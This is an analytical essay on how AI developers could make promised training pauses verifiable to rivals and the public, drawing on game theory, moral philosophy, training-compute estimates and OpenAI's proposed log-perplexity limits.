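A developer might hope that a rival will believe it is holding back because doing so requires a sacrifice. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal, and the usual example is a country that mobilises its troops to show it is serious. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could use costly signals to convince other states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their subject is governments' use of AI, but a developer that wants to reassure a rival faces many of the same difficulties.

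Suppose a company accepts a loss up front, such as six weeks of revenue, to convince the planner that it will hold back. For the loss to show her that the company is honest, it must be one that only an honest company would accept. An honest company has the assurance-game payoffs. If she believes it, it gets 4 from joint restraint instead of 2 from a joint race, so it would give up as much as 2 to be believed. A dishonest company has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If she believes it, it races while she holds back and gets 5 instead of 2, so it would give up as much as 3. The dishonest company would therefore accept any loss that the honest one would.

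Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about states. If an aggressive state stands to gain enough from dominating others, it will accept the disadvantages of looking restrained and wait for its chance.

A penalty that a company incurs only if it breaks its promise works better. Patell and Guest call this tying hands, and the standard case is a public promise, because the audience can punish whoever breaks it. A dishonest company gives up racing if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than the 1 point it would gain. If an auditor catches 80% of racing companies, the penalty has to be over 1.25 points. It has to be over 10 points if the chance of detection is 10%, and no penalty is large enough if nobody can detect the breach.

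The planner would also have to check an up-front sacrifice, since how much a delay sets the company back depends on what it does with its computers in the meantime.

Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest warn that a government's signal of its current intentions may mean little after new people take over, or after the same people find overwhelming power within reach. A developer can replace its chief executive, and one who sincerely wants restraint may feel differently two months later if a competitor has released something better.

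### Leaks and whistleblowers

Even without an auditor, a cheating developer's own staff may expose it, as Jacob Young argued about Anthropic's delay.

Leaks could provide enough detection in the repeated game, which doesn't need much. Suppose that 100 employees know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given quarter. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. That is more than the 12.5% needed at δ = 0.8 but far less than the 50% needed at δ = 0.5. So a patient company might keep its word for fear of leaks, but an impatient one would not.

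The planner can also learn from the absence of leaks, but slowly. If she puts the chance of restraint at 0.53 after hearing the announcement, one quarter without a leak raises it to about 0.58. She would need three such quarters to pass 2/3, and she should keep racing until then.

The assumption of independence overstates the chance of a leak. Employees at one company sign the same confidentiality agreements and hold shares in the same business, so if one keeps quiet, the others probably will too. The planner also has to believe the leak. An anonymous message about a secret run might come from a conscientious engineer, someone with a grudge, or a competitor who wants the agreement to fail. If she can't tell which, she again has to decide whether to believe an announcement, this time from someone she doesn't know.

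### What silence means

So far the planner has weighed evidence that a company is restraining itself. She could also draw a conclusion if a company offers no such evidence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the argument that a sensible buyer assumes the worst about a seller who stays silent. Milgrom imagined a salesman who may keep facts about his product to himself but cannot misreport them. The seller of the best product will prove how good it is, so buyers will conclude that everyone who stays silent has something worse. The seller of the second-best product will then want to prove its quality too, and so on, until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this process unravelling.

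If this held for AI developers, the planner would hardly need to demand proof, because every company that was holding back would offer it and she could assume the rest were racing. But Milgrom's argument assumes that disclosure has no downside for the seller and that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Often neither is true of restraint. A developer may have to expose its methods to prove that a run hasn't started, or it may have no way to prove it.

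*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a buyer can no longer assume the worst about a silent seller if the seller may have no evidence. Some silent sellers had inconclusive tests, and sellers with bad results can hide among them.

Silence is stronger evidence that a company isn't holding back when restraint is easier to prove. Of the planner's 200 companies, 100 are holding back. If half of those can prove it on terms they accept, 50 will do so. That leaves 150 silent companies, of which 50 are holding back, so the planner's estimate that a silent company is holding back falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. If 90 of the 100 could prove their restraint, it would fall to about 0.09.

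People don't always treat silence as bad news, even when they should. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Players nearly always revealed the highest numbers, as the theory predicts, but some withheld middling numbers and earned more by doing so because the guessers weren't suspicious enough. The guessers improved when they got immediate feedback after each round. A planner at an AI company will seldom get such feedback, because she may never learn what a silent competitor was doing.

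Jin and colleagues also review reasons why an honest firm might stay silent. A firm that discloses good news may find it harder to explain its silence later, when the news is worse. Similarly, a developer that proved it had paused once could expect questions the next time it offered no proof. A seller may also avoid collecting information that others could later ask for, and a developer could avoid keeping detailed logs for the same reason.

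CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that a speaker has reason to hesitate when it doesn't know what its audience wants. A developer has the same reason to hesitate if it can't tell whether a rival wants joint restraint or to win.

### Getting by with less proof

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. The first is high trust, which in the example means a high value of the planner's estimate p. The other four concern payoffs. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from joint restraint, lose less by holding back alone, gain less by racing while others hold back, and lose more if everyone races.

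The four payoff factors change how much trust the planner needs. In the original assurance game, she had to be 2/3 sure that the other company would hold back. That threshold falls to 1/2 if joint restraint is worth 5 instead of 4, if holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, if racing against a restrained company is worth 2 instead of 3, or if a joint race is worth 1 instead of 2. With any one of these changes, the bare announcement, which raised her confidence to 0.53 but left her racing in the original game, would be enough for her to hold back.

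People can change some of these payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that regulators can fine companies for neglecting safety and courts can make them pay for the resulting harm, which reduces the reward for racing. Other conditions are harder to change. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be more difficult when the leading companies are closely matched, as the American ones are, because a small advance then decides who is ahead.

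A developer can also reduce what a rival risks by asking for less. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up gradually and in turn, so that nobody has much to gain by cheating at any one step. The same approach could work for restraint. A rival that trusts a promise and pauses for two weeks loses far less if the promise is false than one that pauses for six months, so it can reasonably agree to the shorter pause on much weaker evidence.

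## Why might a developer be obliged to make itself checkable?

The planner at the competing company has a practical reason to want evidence that Anthropic is holding back, but she may not have a moral claim to it. If Anthropic shows her nothing, she may sensibly decide to race, and Anthropic may come to regret that. Even so, Anthropic may not have wronged her, just as a shop that won't let customers try on its shoes loses sales without wronging anybody.

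If a developer owes someone a duty, that person can complain when the developer fails to meet it, and can also waive it. If two rivals agreed never to inspect each other, neither could complain about the other's secrecy. But their agreement wouldn't release either of them from any duty it owed to the public.

At least five arguments might show that a developer has a duty to make its restraint checkable. They differ in who could complain if the developer failed in that duty and in how easily the developer could avoid having it.

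### No restraint without assurance

One argument begins with what rivals owe:

1. Nobody has a duty to hold back without assurance that the others will hold back too.
2. Rivals have no assurance about a developer whose conduct they cannot check.
3. Whoever asks others to hold back must supply what they would need before they had a duty to do so.
4. So a developer that asks rivals to hold back must make its own conduct checkable.

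Immanuel Kant argued in his *Science of Right* (1797), a theory of law and property, that nobody has to show restraint toward others without assurance that they will do the same. Suppose a farmer declares that a field is his, and so tells everyone else to keep off it, though they had no duty to do so before. Kant argued in §8 that they need not comply unless they have a guarantee that he will treat what is theirs in the same way. In §42 he extended this to restraint in general, arguing that people need not refrain from encroaching on someone's possessions if he gives them no equal assurance that he will refrain from encroaching on theirs.

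Thomas Hobbes had come to a similar view in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a government, in a condition he called war, which included both fighting and all the time in which people have no assurance that others won't attack. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he considered two people in this condition who have each promised to do something for the other later. He argued that any reasonable suspicion makes their agreement void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and "does but betray himself to his enemy".

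The suspicion has to be reasonable, so the planner couldn't demand certainty, only enough confidence to justify the risk to her company. Hobbes also held that the cause of the suspicion must arise after the agreement, since a fear that did not stop someone from making a promise should not excuse him from keeping it. A company that agreed to pause knowing it could not check the others therefore couldn't use that as an excuse to break the agreement, so it should ask for evidence before it agrees.

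Kant and Hobbes wrote about what people owe each other as neighbours or as parties to an agreement, but a company that trains a dangerous model may harm people who have agreed to nothing. If training a certain model would be reckless, the planner has a duty not to train it whatever Anthropic does, and she must not endanger the public while she waits for Anthropic's records. The requirement of assurance is more plausible for restraint beyond this duty, such as delaying a model that would be safe enough by itself in order to slow the whole field.

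The inference that a developer must supply evidence because its rivals need it is harder to defend, and neither Kant nor Hobbes drew that kind of inference. Someone who asks a bank for a loan without offering security does not wrong the bank, which can simply refuse. If we say he "must" offer security, we mean only that he won't get the loan without it. Similarly, the argument so far may show only that a developer's request will fail, and deserves to fail, without evidence.

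If rivals have no duty to hold back without assurance, a developer that withholds that assurance may ask them to slow down as a favour, but it should not blame them for carrying on. It should either give them evidence of its own restraint or stop accusing them of wrongdoing.

A developer would owe its rivals more if it had made an agreement with them. Hobbes observed that whoever transfers a right also transfers the means of enjoying it, so far as he can. Someone who sells a mill may not divert the stream that drives it. A company that trades its own restraint for a rival's hopes to slow down without fear of losing, and it can't do that while it has no idea whether the rival has slowed down. So a promise of mutual restraint would seem to include a promise to provide evidence of that restraint.

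But Anthropic announced its November delay without getting any promise from its rivals in exchange. Hobbes would have called this a gift. He thought people who receive a gift should try to give the giver no reasonable cause to regret it, which might mean a rival should not exploit the delay. Even so, a rival can hardly owe gratitude for a delay if it can't tell whether it happened.

For Kant, the duty of people who lack assurance about one another is to enter a shared legal order. In *Science of Right* he argued that one person's will cannot bind everybody, and that only a common will with authority behind it can guarantee security to all. He concluded that people who cannot avoid each other must live under public law, and that each may compel the others to join. In *Force and Freedom*, an interpretation of Kant's political philosophy, Ripstein (2009) stresses that the institutions this requires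 differ in kind from any private association, which has only the powers its members transfer to it.

An auditor that Anthropic invites in has only the powers Anthropic gives it. Its report might persuade the planner, and she might then be wise to hold back, but on Kant's view the auditor still couldn't place her company under an enforceable obligation. Kant's view therefore supports a duty to submit to public inspection better than it supports a duty to arrange one's own inspection.

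### Taking the means to an end

A developer that asks for mutual restraint presumably wants it, and this suggests a simpler argument:

1. The developer seeks mutual restraint.
2. Rivals will not hold back unless they can check the developer's conduct.
3. Whoever seeks an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end.
4. So the developer must either make its conduct checkable or stop seeking mutual restraint.

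A developer that has to open its records because it wants mutual restraint can escape the requirement by giving up that aim. Kant called requirements of this sort "hypothetical imperatives". Rawls (1999) explains in *A Theory of Justice* that they direct people to take effective steps toward an end, and apply only to those who have an aim that a rational person could do without.

A company's intentions may also be unclear, because an executive can be sincere about an aim that the company has never adopted as a plan. Anthropic's intentions were unclear, for example, when it told investors that Amodei's call for pacing did not describe its own timelines.

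Hobbes would have replied that nobody can give up this aim. In *Of Other Laws of Nature* he described his moral rules as theorems about what helps people stay alive, which he thought everyone wants. His most basic rule is that people should seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it. If the AI race threatens everyone's life, as some of the people in it believe, then every developer has reason to seek a way out of it. Rawls likewise thought that people rationally want some things, which he called primary goods, whatever else they want.

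This reply makes the aim much harder to disown, but it applies equally to a developer that has never asked anyone to slow down. It also depends on some hope of success, because showing a rival the evidence achieves nothing if the rival would race even with perfect evidence.

Checkability may not be necessary to get rivals to hold back. A rival that already trusts the developer might hold back without evidence, and a law could make it hold back whether it trusted anyone or not. Amodei, who has asked for legislation, could reasonably think that a law would restrain his rivals more than opening Anthropic's logs to them would. A government enforcing that law would need to inspect Anthropic, but the rivals might not need to.

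If a developer wants mutual restraint, has no better way to get it, and still reveals nothing, it is being irrational or insincere. The planner can point this out and think it less honest. But she can't say it has wronged her, just as a man who wants to save money doesn't wrong his neighbours by spending it.

### Asking for trust that one would refuse

Rivals would have a complaint of their own if the developer were treating them unfairly:

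1. Nobody may demand a trust from others that they would refuse to give in the others' place.
2. A developer that asks rivals to rely on its bare word, but would not rely on theirs, demands such a trust.
3. So it must offer them the kind of evidence that it would want from them, or stop making the demand.

Hobbes held that people making peace should not keep any right that they would not let everyone else keep, and he called those who broke this rule arrogant. He thought the rule followed from a duty to treat others as equals, and he summed up all his laws of nature in a version of the golden rule.

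The leading developers seem reluctant to take each other's word. Anthropic made its June offer conditional on verification, and OpenAI has complained of not knowing what standards its rivals follow. Given these positions, neither company can reasonably expect the other to accept an unverified pause.

A thought experiment in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* gives the rule some further support. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Suppose managers had to choose a rule for restraint claims without knowing whether they ran the leading company or the one in third place. They would hardly choose a rule that let the leader demand proof from the others while they had to take the leader's word. Rawls designed the thought experiment for a society's main institutions, not for competing firms, so the argument here uses only his method, not his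 conclusions.

A developer can be fair to its rivals either by offering more evidence of its own restraint or by asking for less evidence of theirs. If it accepts its rivals' word, it can offer its own in return. It can also offer to open its records when they open theirs, which treats both sides alike but leaves both sets of records closed until one side goes first. Anthropic's conditional offer in June is fair in this sense. Fairness doesn't require a developer to go first, although a rival's refusal may not excuse the developer's silence toward everyone else.

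Equal terms can also burden the leader more, since competitors may learn more from its training logs than it would learn from theirs. Hobbes held that everyone should strive to accommodate others, and he blamed people who insist on keeping what they don't need and others do. By this standard, a leader could fairly withhold the methods that put it ahead, but not a record that competitors need and could not exploit.

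Fairness also affects who should judge whether a developer has kept its commitments. Hobbes argued that nobody is fit to arbitrate his own case, and that if one side may do so then the other may too, which leaves the dispute unresolved. When the two sides disagree about a fact and there is no other evidence, a judge has to rely on a third person's word. Anthropic currently judges its own compliance with its 14-day rule and its pretraining delay. It would probably not accept OpenAI as the only judge of OpenAI's pauses, so it should not expect OpenAI to accept the same arrangement for Anthropic. Hobbes also ruled out any arbitrator who stands to gain if one side wins, because that person has in effect taken a bribe. This could disqualify an assessor whose income depends on the developer.

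### Inviting others to rely on a claim

A developer could avoid the charge of unfairness by asking nothing of its rivals and simply announcing that it has paused. The announcement may create a duty of its own:

1. A public claim of restraint invites other people to rely on it.
2. Whoever invites people to rely on a claim owes them evidence for it.
3. So a developer that publicly claims restraint owes evidence to those it has invited to rely on the claim.

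In an influential account of promising, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that breaking a promise is wrong because of what people owe to those whose expectations they have deliberately raised. He supported this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with the example of a man who has lost his spear across a river and finds a stranger's boomerang on his own bank. The man gets the stranger to throw back the spear by leading him to believe that he will return the boomerang, then walks off with the spear. He has wronged the stranger, even though the two share no government and no custom of promising.

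He derived several duties from this. People must take care not to create false expectations that would cause others a loss. If they have raised an expectation they will not meet, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough. If someone wants to be sure that they will do something, and they deliberately give that assurance, they must do it unless the other person releases them or they have a special justification.

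In 2026, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, which invites less reliance than a promise would. Anthropic could therefore drop a measure without breaking its word, but it should warn people who might still be counting on that measure. OpenAI gave no end date for the pause it announced in September. If it encouraged anyone to rely on that pause, it owes them notice when the pause ends.

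Hobbes held in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* that a bare promise of a future gift doesn't bind the person who makes it, because "tomorrow I will give" is a sign that he has not given yet. On that view, a developer that says it will delay a run and gets nothing in return may change its mind. Scanlon's view seems closer to how people judge such cases. If Amodei had set out to assure the planner that Anthropic would wait until January, and she slowed her own work because of that, she would have a serious complaint if Anthropic started in December without telling her.

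However, none of Scanlon's duties requires anyone to provide proof. A man who promises to water his neighbour's plants has to water them, but he doesn't have to send her photographs. A developer that truthfully says it has delayed a run, and then keeps to its schedule, seems to have done everything Scanlon's principles require.

The strictest of his duties is even harder to apply to a claim that nobody believes. It arises when the speaker has good reason to think he has actually assured the other person. If the planner has told Anthropic that its word means nothing to her, Anthropic has no such reason. To take on this duty to her, a developer would first have to become believable.

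To get from a duty to be honest to a duty to provide evidence, the argument needs a stronger premise about when a speaker's word is not enough. A plausible one is that speakers owe evidence when only they have it, they want the listener to give something up, and the listener would bear the loss if the claim were false. The neighbour risks only a few plants and will see their condition when she gets home, whereas the planner risks her company's position and may never find out what Anthropic was doing.

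Even then, a developer could avoid having to make itself checkable by discouraging others from relying on its claim. It could honestly say, "We have delayed this run, but you cannot check that, so don't plan around it." Its duty is therefore to either support the claim or qualify it, whichever it chooses.

This obligation might lead companies to announce fewer pauses, since a company that pauses in secret owes nobody any evidence. But a developer can qualify its claim in one sentence. It would lose some of the credit an unqualified claim might have earned, and it had given outsiders little reason to grant that credit.

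People other than rivals can rely on a restraint claim. A legislator may decide a strict law is unnecessary because the companies are already pacing themselves, and an engineer may take a job at the developer that seems most careful. If the developer meant to influence them, it owes them the same honesty it owes its rivals.

### People put at risk

A developer that makes no claims and asks nothing of anyone may still be doing something dangerous. This gives a further argument, which doesn't depend on rivals at all:

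1. The developer's work exposes other people to a risk of serious harm that they have not accepted.
2. Whoever exposes people to such a risk owes them evidence that it is keeping the risk within acceptable limits.
3. If the developer's case for being safe rests partly on holding back, that evidence has to cover the restraint.
4. So the developer must make its restraint checkable, whether or not its rivals respond.

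Unlike a company that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated, a developer that asks for restraint can't easily deny that it exposes people to such a risk, because the danger is its reason for asking. Competition may add to the danger. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that fast development is leading companies to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

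Brundage had considered what outsiders would need to know in an essay of October 2024, soon after he left OpenAI. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, calls a developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. He thinks that outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

- The developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that thieves could use it to cause one.
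- The developer's statements about how it assesses and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology, and what uses it restricts, are complete and accurate.
- It isn't planning to harm anyone deliberately, and outsiders would see signs early enough to act if that changed.

Brundage wants completeness as well as accuracy, which is much more than honesty requires. A developer could describe one postponed run truthfully and not mention another that it had started. Brundage calls for research, trials and policies that would make this evidence possible, but he does not say that developers have a moral duty to provide it. If that duty exists, his four conditions are a fair guide to what people at risk could ask for.

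The people at risk from AI have to decide now which developers to let continue, and they can't tell a careful company that keeps its methods to itself from a careless one that has been lucky. A developer therefore has a reason to demonstrate that its work is safe, even if it has harmed nobody. Someone might object that the effort should go into making AI safe instead, but the two aims overlap, because a developer can't honestly demonstrate that its work is safe unless it is.

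It is harder to say who should receive the evidence. Drivers put pedestrians at risk and owe them safe brakes, but they do not have to show them to each pedestrian. In many places, an inspector checks the brakes on everyone's behalf. A developer could probably meet its duty to the public similarly, by giving an independent body full access and letting it publish a verdict. The duty does not by itself entitle every citizen, or any competitor, to read the training logs.

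The argument also covers only part of a developer's restraint. People at risk need to know whether Anthropic has secured its weights well enough for the next model it trains. They have less reason to care whether it had really planned to start training that model in November, though this matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether it gave something up. A developer that has never paused owes the public as much evidence about its risks as one that has.

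### What rivals could claim and what the public could claim

The arguments lead to different duties, and the developer can avoid most of them by changing what it says or asks for.

| Argument | Who could complain | When the developer would owe no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Rivals that have agreed to hold back in exchange | It has made no agreement and blames nobody for racing |
| Means to an end | Nobody | It gives up the aim, or has a better means |
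| Fairness | Rivals from which it demands proof or trust | It asks no more of them than it offers |
| Honesty | Anyone it has invited to rely on its claim | It tells them not to rely on the claim |
| Accountability | People its work puts at risk | Its work poses no serious risk to them |

Rivals' claims on a developer come mostly from how it has dealt with them. They can waive these claims, and they lose some of them if they refuse to offer the same terms. The public's claim to evidence about risk comes from the danger, so it doesn't depend on what any company has promised, and no company can waive it on the public's behalf. If Anthropic and OpenAI inspected each other and were both satisfied, that would settle their claims on each other, but the public would still know only that two companies with a shared interest in looking careful had approved of each other.

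The developer's duty to rivals can also conflict with its duty to the public, because records that would reassure a rival might help a thief. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that transparency meant to signal good intentions can clash with privacy and security. When disclosure would harm the public, the duty to the public should come first. A developer should not give a competitor a description of its security weaknesses to prove that it paused to fix them, but it could show that description to an inspector who keeps it secret.

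### Why not leave it to governments?

The usual answer to a lack of assurance is that a public authority should supply it. In §42 of his book, Rawls distinguishes the isolation problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard case, from the assurance problem. In the assurance problem, people are willing to do their part in a shared scheme but want to know that the others are doing theirs. Rawls thought that an authority with the power to impose penalties would maintain their confidence, and that even a general belief in its effectiveness could help a great deal.

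A developer might say that verification is the government's job and that it owes nothing until the government acts. This argument has some force, because a law would bind all the companies in a country at once. Brundage argues in favour of regulation that when the law requires every company to share certain information, no company takes a commercial risk by sharing it alone.

But no government has authority over all the developers. The US government could inspect Anthropic and OpenAI, but it couldn't send inspectors into a Chinese company without the Chinese government's consent. Hobbes cited the relations between kings as a real example of a condition of war, because no power stood over them and they kept forts and spies against one another. Governments can reach agreements, but they then face their own assurance problem.

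A developer also has duties while the authority doesn't exist. Rawls held that people have a natural duty to help establish just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when they can do so without too great a burden on themselves. This duty would count against lobbying to block inspection or destroying records that a future inspector would need, though it would not require a developer to publish its logs right away. A developer that asks the government for a law on pacing has a particular reason to keep records for inspectors, since the law would be hard to enforce without them.

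Leading companies could also set an example before any law exists. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how well-intentioned companies might use their position to make certain signals normal among their competitors. It also warns about fakeability, or how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it stands for. If developers were expected to announce pauses, some might do so without pausing. A norm of letting someone check the pauses would be harder to satisfy dishonestly.

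A developer can owe only what it can provide, and Brundage admits that good evidence is hard to produce. AI has many uses, so a system that is harmless in one person's hands may be harmful in another's. He points out that Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions tests even though cars are much simpler than AI. When he wrote, he thought no company's pre-release testing had come close to the standard he was proposing.

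A developer that can't yet prove it is holding back still has a duty, though a more limited one. Hobbes thought that if a promise turns out to be impossible to keep, the person who made it still owes its value or, failing that, a sincere effort to do as much as he can. By the same reasoning, the developer should provide the weaker evidence it has, say plainly how weak it is, and help develop something better.

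Brundage suggests ways to start. Like Askell and colleagues, he would have companies open up gradually and in turn. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence behind it, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for exposing false claims. He also wants high-profile trials of verification, modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Two AI companies could run a similar test of a pause. One would leave a group of computers idle in some weeks and train an unimportant model on them in others, and the other company's engineers would try to identify the idle weeks.

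## What do published figures and safety reports prove?

A developer can publish figures about its training runs and reports on its safety practices instead of letting rivals inspect anything. This takes fewer resources than an inspection, and everyone can read the results at the same time. But the developer usually writes the material itself, so outsiders can't treat it as verification unless somebody else can test it. A published figure may still help a rival if a false one would be hard to produce or easy to expose later.

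### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders estimate it by multiplying four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A chip's utilisation is the share of its top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

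Outsiders rarely know all four quantities. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but gives neither the duration nor the utilisation. A run of 120 days at 50% utilisation would use almost seven times as much compute as one of 30 days at 30%.

Microsoft has been more forthcoming about MAI-Base-2, a model it pretrained in August and September 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the run used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip has a top speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% utilisation, the total is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But these chips run about twice as fast when they do less precise arithmetic. If Microsoft used the faster setting at the same utilisation,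 the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold for California's main law on frontier AI. So even with these details, an outsider couldn't be sure whether the run crossed the threshold.

The formula is more useful for ruling out training runs. Even at perfect utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the first example could have performed no more than about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A rival who could count the chips would know that they hadn't been used to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, but not whether they had been used to train a smaller model, used to serve customers or left idle. A chip count also can't confirm that Anthropic postponed its run, because a company that could have begun pretraining in November has enough chips for it either way. To find out how the chips were used, the rival would need an inspector with access to the machines or their records.

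Compute is also a weak measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI used a smaller model and put more work into post-training. A rival who watched only the compute figures might have thought OpenAI was holding back.

Better methods have a similar effect. Microsoft claims that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. If that is right, DeepSeek would need 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match what Microsoft could do with 5 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore keep a promise not to use more compute than last time and still train a much better model.

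### Who publishes it

Few developers disclose how much compute they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their main models. Nine of the indicators concern compute, including how much the final training run used, how long it took and how the company divides its computers among its teams. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final run, and neither is a leader in the race that worries Anthropic and OpenAI.

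The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

This was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised readers to interpret the fall cautiously because the Index had changed its indicators. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no compute figure in 2025. A company that publishes figures voluntarily can stop when the next one would be awkward.

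The scores also measure disclosure, not accuracy. A company can earn the point for training compute with a number that no outsider has checked.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented log-perplexity as a different measure of progress. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

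A language model reads text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would score (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, or about 0.92, while one that was always certain and always right would score 0.

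OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts the scores into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. The conversion uses natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki linked to it |
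|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| An unreleased model | Reportedly about 0.73 | 48% | None given |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

Pachocki argued that pretraining gives a model most of its latent abilities, and that later training draws them out. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score, so he wanted a limit on the score itself, because a test for a particular dangerous skill can't detect one that nobody has thought of. Earlier experiments offer some independent support for using perplexity this way, since it predicted how well models did on 74 multiple-choice tasks better than their size or training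 compute did.

Log-perplexity also avoids one weakness of compute as a measure. If a developer finds a method that needs half as many operations, its compute figure falls, but its log-perplexity still shows how good the model is. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it was better than compute because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

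### A limit that developers would promise not to cross

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve in safety research before exceeding it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one.

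A developer could apply such a limit before starting a full training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final score on its internal code from much smaller runs. So a company that agreed not to go below, say, 0.70 would have a fair idea whether a planned run would break the agreement.

The proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to tie industry AI limits to perplexity sets no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

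The lack of a verifier matters more when a company claims to be obeying a limit than when it advertises a model. A company that exaggerates how good its model is may disappoint customers when they try it, but a company under a limit is tempted to make its model look worse than it is, which is much easier. It could report the score of an unfinished version, or leave its best model off the chart. It could also train on less code, which would probably worsen the model's score on a code test while the model improved at other things. OpenAI admits that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what it trained them on.

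Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements because they have neither the test text nor the unreleased models. If OpenAI published the text, other developers might train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores would improve without their models becoming more capable. A common test would need someone to hold the text privately and run it on every company's models. That person would also need a way to confirm that each company had submitted its best model.

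### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft showed how a shared test might work. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the base version of its MAI-2 model, apparently the same MAI-Base-2, had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text. Mowshowitz quotes the full statement, in which Suleyman puts the model in "the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called the two models' scores directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's text, with permission, and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

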